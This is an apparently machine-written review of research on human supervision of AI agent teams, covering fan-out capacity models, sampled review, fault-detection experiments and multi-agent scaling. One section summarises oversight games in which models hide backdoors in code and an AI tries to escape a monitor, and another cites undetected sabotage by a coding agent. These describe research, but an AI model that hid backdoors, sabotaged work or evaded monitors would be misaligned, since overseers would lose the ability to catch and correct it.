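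Most of this effort is thought, which researchers cannot time directly, so they estimate it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how long robots stay active and how many one person can run, then calculate the effort with the fan-out equation. If agents run for 45 minutes and a supervisor can keep only four of them busy, the supervisor in effect spends 45 / (4 − 1) = 15 minutes on each. If the visible work takes 10 minutes, the other five are effort that an observer would not see.

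### Time agents spend waiting

The missing minutes may be time in which an agent needs help and does not get it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With five minutes of waiting, the example above becomes 45 / (10 + 5) + 1 = 4 agents. An agent waits either because the supervisor is busy with another one or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help.

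Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulation in which 12 people, most with military or pilot training, each supervised four uncrewed aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. They each used one of four displays, which ranged from a table of text to a system that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including both waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

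One display warned people of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of what the aircraft were doing. Only three people used each display, so the differences between the displays are uncertain. For agent teams, the more useful result is that most of the delay came from problems people had not noticed, and faster review would not shorten that delay.

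Supervisors can also misjudge how long an agent can safely run. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can operate by itself from the time a person believes it can. In the paper's study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. The paper's own model predicts a larger shortfall as the gap between these two times grows. Suppose an agent can run alone for 45 minutes and each interaction takes 10. A supervisor who trusts it for only 20 minutes has a fan-out of 20/10 + 1 = 3, while one who trusts it for 90 minutes may leave it stuck or off course for the last 45.

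### When longer runs widen a person's reach

The formula seems to promise that agents able to work alone for longer will let each person supervise more of them. Whether they do depends on how long the review takes, as these calculations show:

| Change from the starting point | NT (min) | IT (min) | WT (min) | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Agents wait five minutes for help | 45 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
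| Runs and reviews both grow tenfold | 450 | 100 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Runs grow tenfold, reviews threefold | 450 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Runs grow tenfold, reviews twentyfold | 450 | 200 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Runs grow tenfold, reviews stay the same | 450 | 10 | 0 | 46 |

When agents work alone for longer, one person can oversee more of them only if review time grows more slowly than the work. This may well happen where a program can check the result, as with a formal proof. But review can grow faster than the work if later steps build on earlier choices, because the reviewer then has to trace a fault back through hours of decisions. A supervisor can also lose the time saved by having to write longer instructions. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons well for long periods but needs its orders in formal logic, and writing them takes all the time its independence saves.

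The last row of the table is the most suspect. A fan-out of 46 could mean that better tools let the supervisor check ten times as much work in ten minutes, or equally that the supervisor now checks a tenth of the work. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it measures how many agents a person can keep busy, and that number is high even if the supervisor approves everything at a glance.

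### How effort grows with the size of the team

Fan-out covers teams in which every machine needs its own share of attention. In *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) treat this as one of three classes of human effort. They borrow the notation computer scientists use to describe how a program's running time grows with its input, with n as the number of robots.

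An operator's effort is constant, O(1), when one action directs any number of robots, such as drawing a region on a map and leaving the robots to search it without colliding. It grows linearly, O(n), when robots work independently and each needs the same attention, as when rescuers assign each robot its own search area. A company can meet this growing demand by adding supervisors.

The effort of coordinating robots that depend on one another, such as several pushing the same box, grows faster than linearly with their number, O(>n). If a supervisor had to check every pair of agents for conflicts, 8 agents would require 28 checks and 16 would require 120. Adding supervisors helps less here, since they would also have to coordinate with each other.

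Whether an operator's effort stays constant as agents are added depends on the task as well as on the machines. Kolling and colleagues note that controlling a swarm no longer takes constant effort once the operator has to split it and command the parts separately. The refund supervisor's effort is close to constant while one rule covers every return, but it rises if electronics, clothing and gifts each need their own rule.

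An orchestrator is meant to keep the supervisor's effort constant as a team grows, instead of letting it rise linearly with the number of agents. Zhou gives this reason for the orchestrator in OrchVis. Eight agents that each need ten minutes of help an hour would need 80 minutes in total, more than one person can give. If an orchestrator handles their questions and sends the supervisor one report an hour, the supervisor might spend 15 minutes on it whether the team has eight agents or eighty.

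The work that needs checking still grows with the team. The supervisor now has to trust that the orchestrator divided the goal sensibly, gave every agent the right instructions and answered their questions as the supervisor would have. The orchestrator's report also has to include the problems that matter. If it covers only 60% of the faults, even a perfect reader can't find more than that from the report.

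How much a summary can safely leave out depends on what the person needs to control. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a foraging swarm. Those who saw only its estimated centre and average direction did about as well as those who saw every robot's position, since steering a swarm requires little more than that. In the refund team, by contrast, a person who sees only a total of 35 refusals can't tell that five of them were made by counting from the wrong date.

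### Reading everything, or reading a sample

A supervisor who does not want to rely on summaries could try to read the agents' full output. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured how fast agents produce it in about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their everyday work. While generating, Claude Code produced a median of 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9, with wide variation. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word.

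Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) converts this to about 5.3 tokens a second. At that rate, one agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads.

That ratio holds only while the agent is writing, and agents spend more than half of their response time running tools. Zhu and colleagues recorded 2,783 hours of response time, during which the agents produced about 187 million tokens, or 19 a second, which is still three and a half times reading speed. The average request took 4.3 minutes and produced roughly 4,800 tokens, which would take 15 minutes to read. The fan-out formula then gives 4.3/15 + 1, or about 1.3, so a person who read everything could not keep even two agents busy.

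This calculation is crude. The token counts include reasoning that users cannot see, which made up about 41% of Codex's output, and nobody needs to read every file search. But code usually takes longer to understand than ordinary prose. Even if only a third of the output needed reading, one agent would fill most of a reader's time, and eight would produce far more than anyone could read.

Most supervisors will therefore read a sample. The chance of catching any one fault is then

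P(catch) = share of the work reviewed × chance of spotting the fault when reviewing it

A supervisor who has six hours a day for review and needs half an hour to check a run properly can check 12 runs a day. If the agents finish 60 runs a day, the supervisor can check 20% of them. If the supervisor spots 60% of the faults in those runs, they catch 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all faults.

If one run in twenty has a fault, the team makes three faults a day, and the supervisor finds about one every three days. If the company then doubles the number of agents, the supervisor finds no more faults than before, because they still check only 12 runs. Faults that get through rise from 2.6 to 5.6 a day, but a manager who looks only at the number of faults found would see no change.

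The supervisor could instead skim all 60 runs for six minutes each, but would catch more faults that way only by spotting more than 12% of them. The 60% assumed for a careful check may also be too high. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. If a careful check had only a 6% chance of spotting a fault, a supervisor who reviewed a fifth of the work would catch about one fault in eighty.

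Sampling works much better against faults that recur, as in the audit of refusals. If the same misreading affects ten runs and the supervisor has a 12% chance of catching it in each, the chance of catching it at least once is 72%, provided the supervisor can recognise it.

A well-chosen sample can include a larger share of the faults. Olsen and Goodrich compare the options to a guard watching security cameras. Showing each camera in turn gives every one equal time but can miss a fast intrusion. Showing the camera with the most movement is quicker but fails on a windy night, when it shows waving trees. Similarly, an orchestrator that sends the supervisor only its lowest-confidence cases would miss a misreading made with high confidence, so part of the sample should stay random.

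### Agents that oversee other agents

If people can check only a fraction of the work, other agents could check the rest. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model how well this might work when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They describe oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model receives a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

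p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H and E_G are the two ratings in that game. Equal ratings give an even chance. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then relate skill at each game to general ability, which they measure by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expect skill to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise with general ability after that, and level off once the model plays as well as possible. The slopes matter most, because oversight gets easier with better models if Guards improve faster than Houdinis, and harder if Houdinis improve faster.

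They tested four games with language models in both roles:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge chooses between them.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program that still passes its tests, and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

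In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained little. Backdoor Code was more worrying because Houdinis improved faster than Guards. Their gains came from writing working backdoors more often, not from hiding them better.

The second half of the study is about whether oversight could proceed in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Smaller gaps in capability make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. Two stages with an 80% chance each have a 64% chance overall.

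Extra stages help only if the overseer's job is easier than the evader's to begin with. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and the total ability gap is 400 points. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one stage and 6% with two. If Guards start with a 400-point advantage, it succeeds 50% of the time with one stage, 58% with two and 52% with four.

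Using the slopes from their experiments and the best number of stages for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate these chances of success across a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half of the time by guessing, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. The chances of success generally fall further as the gap widens. A company would also have to succeed repeatedly. With a 1% risk of failure each time, the chance of avoiding any failure falls to about half after 69 rounds.

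These are rough estimates for an unusually hard case. The games are simple, the experimenters told the Houdinis to deceive, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. The calculation also assumes that the outcome of one stage does not affect the next, and that the slopes stay the same beyond the models tested. Most agents in a refund team are not trying to evade anyone, and a company could remove the capability gap by choosing an overseer as capable as its workers.

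But these games do not capture the errors that an equally capable orchestrator may share with its workers. If they all use the same model, they may all misread "30 days" in the same way, and the orchestrator would then confirm every wrong refusal. A different model, or a person who knows what the shop meant, would probably catch more of these errors.

### What the models leave out

Crandall and colleagues state their upper limit for independent robots, meaning that no robot can do another's job and none affects another's performance. The agents in a refund team are not independent in either sense, because they are interchangeable and share notes. A single bad note can mislead all eight agents, and correcting it may be enough to correct them all.

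Shared causes also make several agents request help at once, which averages don't show. In the example with a fan-out of 5.5, one supervisor can manage five agents if they need help at different times. If a software update breaks all five at once, the last one waits 40 minutes while the supervisor deals with the other four.

More attention is not always better. In some of the swarm experiments that Kolling and colleagues review, it was better to delay a new command because the robots were still settling after the previous one. Fan-out models do not include this benefit of leaving machines alone. Similarly, a supervisor could slow agents down by repeatedly changing their instructions while they are still reconciling their work.

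The most serious gap concerns silent defects. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that closes in quickly on its target while heading into a dead end, so its measured progress is excellent until it has to turn back. Neglect time calculated from that progress would be far too long, because the robot went wrong well before its progress dropped.

Waiting time can in principle account for this, but it sharply lowers the estimate. If a fault goes unnoticed for five hours, the earlier example becomes 45 / (10 + 300) + 1, or about 1.1 agents, even though all five appear to be working. Better displays do not necessarily help. ParallelPilot, the dashboard that Long and colleagues built for developers, alerts them when an agent finishes, hits an error, asks a question or stalls, but these alerts do not show whether the work is correct. Developers who used it ran about one more agent at their busiest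 but did not feel significantly more in control.

Finally, the formulas assume that the supervisor's skill stays constant. If people lose skill as agents take over routine work, as Mitchell and colleagues expect, they will take longer over each review and find fewer faults. A team of agents could then become too large for its supervisor within months, even if it gains no agents.

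## Experiments with people who supervise agents

The capacity models depend on how often reviewers spot faults in the work they check, and the sampling example assumed a rate of 60%. In 2026, researchers measured this rate by asking people to review agents' work that contained known faults. Most of the rates they found were below 60%.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

*Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) is the most detailed of these experiments. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote a function straight into a file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could move on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only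 basic functions and might miss errors.

Each participant received correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways:

- Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task.
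- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as reading code, rereading the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted fault.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code worked. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Average confidence varied only from 3.8 to 4.5 between tasks, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%.

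With a detection rate of 39%, a supervisor who reviews a fifth of the work would catch about 8% of all faults, instead of the 12% calculated earlier.

### Why extra checks missed the fault

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but their extra checks often could not have revealed the fault. They rarely failed for lack of checking.

One task shows why. Participants asked the agent for a function that adds up a member's charges, subtracts refunds and leaves out cancelled charges. The faulty version treated refunds like cancellations and left them out too. Suppose a participant tries some invented amounts:

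| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code | Reveals the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charge of £40 | £40 | £40 | No |
| A charge of £40 and a cancelled charge of £25 | £40 | £40 | No |
| A charge of £40 and a refund of £40 | £0 | £40 | Yes |

The test with a cancelled charge addresses one of the requirements, but both versions of the code pass it. Only a test with a refund distinguishes them. Even then, the participant has to notice that £40 is the wrong answer, correct the code and test it again.

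Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40, participants examined a specific risk raised by the requirements. They looked at the wrong risk in five of those 40 and produced evidence of the fault in the other 35. They overlooked that evidence in five tasks and recognised the fault in 30, and they fixed it in 26 of those 30. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

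The largest loss therefore came when people decided what to test, before anyone saw any evidence. Similarly, a refund supervisor would need to test a case like the kettle, where the order date and delivery date give different answers.

The refund fault was the easiest of the six to catch, and nine of 12 participants fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest fault. In that one, the code wrongly merged two gym classes when one ended exactly as the next began. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted, so it is a poor estimate of how often people would catch faults in other work.

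### Skill, time and recent failures

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The result for programming skill fits the concern that people who supervise agents will catch fewer faults if they lose skill in the underlying work, but the experiment did not test whether using agents causes that loss.

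Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer that measured oversight by clicks and messages could therefore mistake a careful reviewer for an idle one. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish good oversight from bad.

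Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their ratings of confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with failed checks, but in one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, people supervising a reliable agent would probably be less alert to defects, since the previous task was almost always correct. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test overseers, and these might then have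 to be frequent if they are also meant to keep people alert.

Participants improved with practice, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Feedback on the earlier tasks may have helped, although the study had no comparison group without it. One participant concluded from the feedback that there might be "a trap in the questions", which few people would suspect in ordinary work.

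Warnings do not guarantee attention either. In the sabotage experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 56% of developers accepted malicious code even after a monitor warned them about it. A failed check that blocks the next step, as in the Python tasks, is harder to ignore.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

A programmer can run code to see what it does, but for much other work the supervisor has only the agent's answer and a record of how it got there. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how well people find errors in such records in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code, and records its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

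In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to find the right answer.

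The aquarium task also had no single correct interpretation. Daily ticket prices varied, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures, such as the average or the maximum. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw results, so specifying the task completely at the start would not have removed the need for review.

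For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants' explanations suggest another cause. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to that process.

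The third study compared the original record with a new display built around the checklist. Participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could search the web. They were right in 73% of cases with the original record and 77% with the new display, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. Working back from the reported averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and the whole improvement came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one.

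People who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new display, instead of 271. But those who missed one were more confident in their judgement with the new display, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed to this, because the researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside that requirement. In the refund team, the list of assumptions would expose the mistake only if a person or program had recognised "counted from the order date" as an assumption.

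### Running several agents at once

Most of these participants reviewed one piece of work at a time. Long and colleagues tested what happens when people run several agents. They studied ParallelPilot, a dashboard that tracks agents and helps users plan which tasks can run at the same time. Sixteen developers from one company worked on two small apps, one with the dashboard and one with their usual kind of coding tools. They had 20 minutes per app to complete six tickets (requests for specific changes).

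| Measure | Without the dashboard | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%. The developers got much better at knowing when an agent needed them, but not at knowing what to do about it. The small gains in control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant, though with only 16 people the study could have missed a modest improvement.

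The gain in speed is weak evidence about oversight because the tasks did not require anyone to review code or merge the agents' changes. The researchers confirmed that completed tickets corresponded to real changes in the code, but did not measure how well developers verified them. Nine of the 16 developers said neither set-up made the output easier to verify. Carefully reviewing each ticket might have used up part of the time saved.

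Some developers also felt less familiar with the work when they used the dashboard. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing whenever they switched agents, which was tiring but refreshed their memory. One said that with the dashboard they ended up "not thinking as hard".

People can run more agents than the peak of 3.25 seen here. The developers had only six tickets, one of which depended on another, and two required changes to the same file. Most of the developers were also fairly new to running agents in parallel. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 others with more experience, who typically ran three sessions at once. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one who described giving small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. Nobody measured how many faults went undetected.

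### Supervising an agent that serves customers

Field experiments can show whether supervision works when people have jobs to do and customers to satisfy. The experiment closest to the refund team's situation took place at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 680,676 customer service chats handled by 647 workers in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Taobao's owner, Alibaba, randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some of their standardised chats, while they handled the rest of their chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

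Supervisors could watch the agent's chats and take over at any time. Monitoring software also passed them chats that seemed likely to fail because the problem was beyond the agent's ability or the customer was frustrated.

In the standardised chats, the agent and its supervisors were 16.8% faster than workers without an agent. Customers were no more likely to get in touch again about the same problem. But their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. To see where supervision worked, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone:

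| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers returning within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor took over unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
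| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Supervisors repaired technical failures well, though this took them longer than handling the chat from the start. They did much worse with frustrated customers. The software usually flagged those chats late, and by then supervisors made less effort, writing fewer messages, asking fewer questions and offering fewer solutions. When supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, they did so earlier and the damage was smaller.

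Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is what matters. This is plausible but less certain than the overall results, because nobody randomly assigned chats to be flagged early or late. Supervisors may have chosen to take over chats that were easier to save. Pay may also have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus only on chats outside the agent's range.

Relying on escalation can miss poorly rated chats. The chats that nobody took over were rated far lower than comparable human chats, yet the software had not escalated them and supervisors had not chosen to step in. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings mainly to the agent's communication style, since it resolved problems about as often as people did. A supervisor who looked only at speed and repeat contacts would have judged these chats a success. Only 17% of all chats received a rating.

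Supervisors gave more attention to the customers they served themselves, whose chats became slightly faster and received slightly better ratings. Across all chats, Alibaba's service became 3.2% faster, with no significant change in quality. Agents have improved greatly since 2024, and an agent today would probably need help in far fewer than 65% of its chats, but it is unclear whether supervisors would still notice the ones that do need help.

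### Whether adding a person improves the result

These experiments measure how well people oversee an agent, but advocates of an AI-first approach can ask whether the result would be better without people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that it would. The paper combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). Combinations did better when people alone outperformed the AI than when the AI alone outperformed people.

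Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the evidence with studies of generative AI, which AI agents found, screened and analysed. In data from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so the second result is based on much less data. Performance was better when people and AI took different parts of a task, although this may reflect other features of those studies.

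The same pattern appears in medicine. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) covers 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The shortfall against the AI was small in one melanoma setting, where it was about a quarter of the gain over working alone and barely distinguishable from chance.

A person can make a good system worse by rejecting correct work. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, which made careful review worthwhile. If an agent instead gave 1,000 answers and only 50 were wrong, a reviewer performing at the rates measured with the original record would catch about 27 of the wrong answers but also reject about 79 correct ones. Those rates come from very few cases, and nobody rejected a correct answer with the new display. But the calculation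 shows why review has to become more accurate as agents become more reliable, or at least why a rejection should lead to a second look instead of a reversal.

Other results favour keeping people involved. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* also reports a coding benchmark in which the agent alone solved 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. In a data science competition described in the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), the strongest entries combined human judgement with AI. People decided when results were unsatisfactory, worked out the likely cause and formulated the next instruction. However, competitors chose their own methods, so part of that success may be due to the skill of the people involved.

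Many trials compare people assisted by AI only with unassisted people. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) found that an agent made administrators who manage access to company systems 48% more accurate on average, but it did not measure whether they relied on the agent too much. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams working with AI performed best. This result supports giving teams AI, but it does not show how well they would supervise agents that act on their own.

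The comparisons support the AI-first position for tasks that the AI does better than people and where someone can score the result. They are weaker evidence for removing oversight altogether. Researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, while a company has to choose in advance. Average performance also gives little weight to rare but very damaging faults. And someone has to decide what counts as correct before anyone can score the AI.

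### The missing experiment with a large team

No published experiment appears to have tested one person supervising a large orchestrated team of agents built on language models. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) comes close in that its participants steer and refine plans for such a team, shown as a diagram of subtasks and the data that passes between them. But changing a plan is only part of supervising a team's work. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes people supervising an orchestrator and eight specialist agents on an astronomy project, but it is a case study with no comparison group.

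Robotics researchers have tested larger groups. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) cites a study on whether a person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds. Results from robot groups may not apply to agents whose supervisors have to judge individual decisions.

The existing experiments are also short and somewhat artificial. The coding studies used small tasks that took minutes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw a web agent by watching recordings, which kept its behaviour the same for everyone but meant it could not respond to them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu criticise the field in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* (2026) for concentrating on artificial verification tasks and indirect measures. A session of an hour or two cannot show what happens to a supervisor's attention after months of approving requests. Participants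 could also supervise less carefully than they would at work, because they have little reason to care about an invented task, or more carefully, because they know someone is watching.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends measuring whether people detect a problem, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort it takes, and whether the system recovers. Experiments with a large team of agents would also have to vary what the supervisor sees, because someone who approves only the plan cannot catch an error in a single action, and someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters. Researchers could hide one ambiguous rule, such as a refund deadline of "30 days", among several weeks of routine refunds, and give some supervisors summaries and others a random sample of cases. They could then count how many customers the agents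 wrongly turned away before anyone noticed, and how many of those refusals the supervisor reversed.

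## Experiments on agent teams working without people

When an agent makes an error that no person catches, its teammates may correct it or build on it. Experiments on teams without a human supervisor show when each happens and what a supervisor would have to find.

### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with centralised, distributed and hybrid teams, and with a fourth kind of team in which agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The tests covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions, and each team shared a computing budget equal to the single agent's.

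| Tasks | Score of one agent | Change with a central orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

These changes are relative. In finance, for example, teams with an orchestrator raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of about 81%. Distributed teams improved on a single agent in web research and office work, but by less than 10%. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

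Teams gained most where the work could be divided. For a financial question, one agent could follow regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three short steps, each of which depends on the one before. The team still had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, and their messages used up budget that the task needed.

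Each worker on the refund team handles its own customers, so having several lets the team process more cases even if no single decision improves. The results of Kim and colleagues matter more to a company that wants several agents to work on the same problem.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The evidence for this is mixed, though they call it their most robust finding. The rule held in 94% of the model and task combinations they checked in software and command-line work. But in their statistical model, the effect is no longer significant once they allow for having only six sets of tasks. If the rule is right, teams will add less to accuracy on any given task as models improve.

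They also found that coordination quickly used up the fixed budget as teams grew. The number of reasoning turns grew faster than the number of agents, and beyond three or four agents, each had little budget left for its own work. In tests with teams of up to nine, one older Google model did best with seven agents, while a stronger one did best with fewer. These limits depend on the fixed budget. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had far more computing power to share when they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

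The models in these tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now at least about a year old. Kim and colleagues checked their predictions on newer models, but only for web research, where their estimates of team scores were off by about six percentage points on average. There appears to be no direct replication with models from late 2026. The closest newer work is *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at a size of about eight, but low token use doesn't mean a team's work is correct.

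### How errors grow with and without an orchestrator

The best-known figures from Kim and colleagues concern the growth of errors. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central orchestrator. These figures are easy to misread because they do not count wrong answers. They estimate, from the tokens in each run's record, how much extra work failures of coordination caused. The growth in failed tasks was much smaller:

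| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failed tasks relative to one agent | Extra work from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Distributed | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The third column is calculated from the second. For example, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Kim and colleagues put the ratio for teams at about 1.1 to 1.3. An orchestrator would not prevent three quarters of a company's wrong decisions, even though 4.4 is about a quarter of 17.2.

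Independent agents have the highest value on the measure of extra work, even though they never communicate and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the measure did not by itself predict performance.

Orchestrators reduced some types of error more than others. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8–25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with a central orchestrator and 24.1% for teams of independent agents. Contradictions also became less common with an orchestrator, probably because it compared the workers' reasoning before combining it. Calculation errors fell less, and they rose slightly in hybrid teams, where agents report to an orchestrator and also talk to one another. Hybrid teams also had a new kind of error, such as a misread message or a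 conflict over who should do what, in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for teams with a central orchestrator alone.

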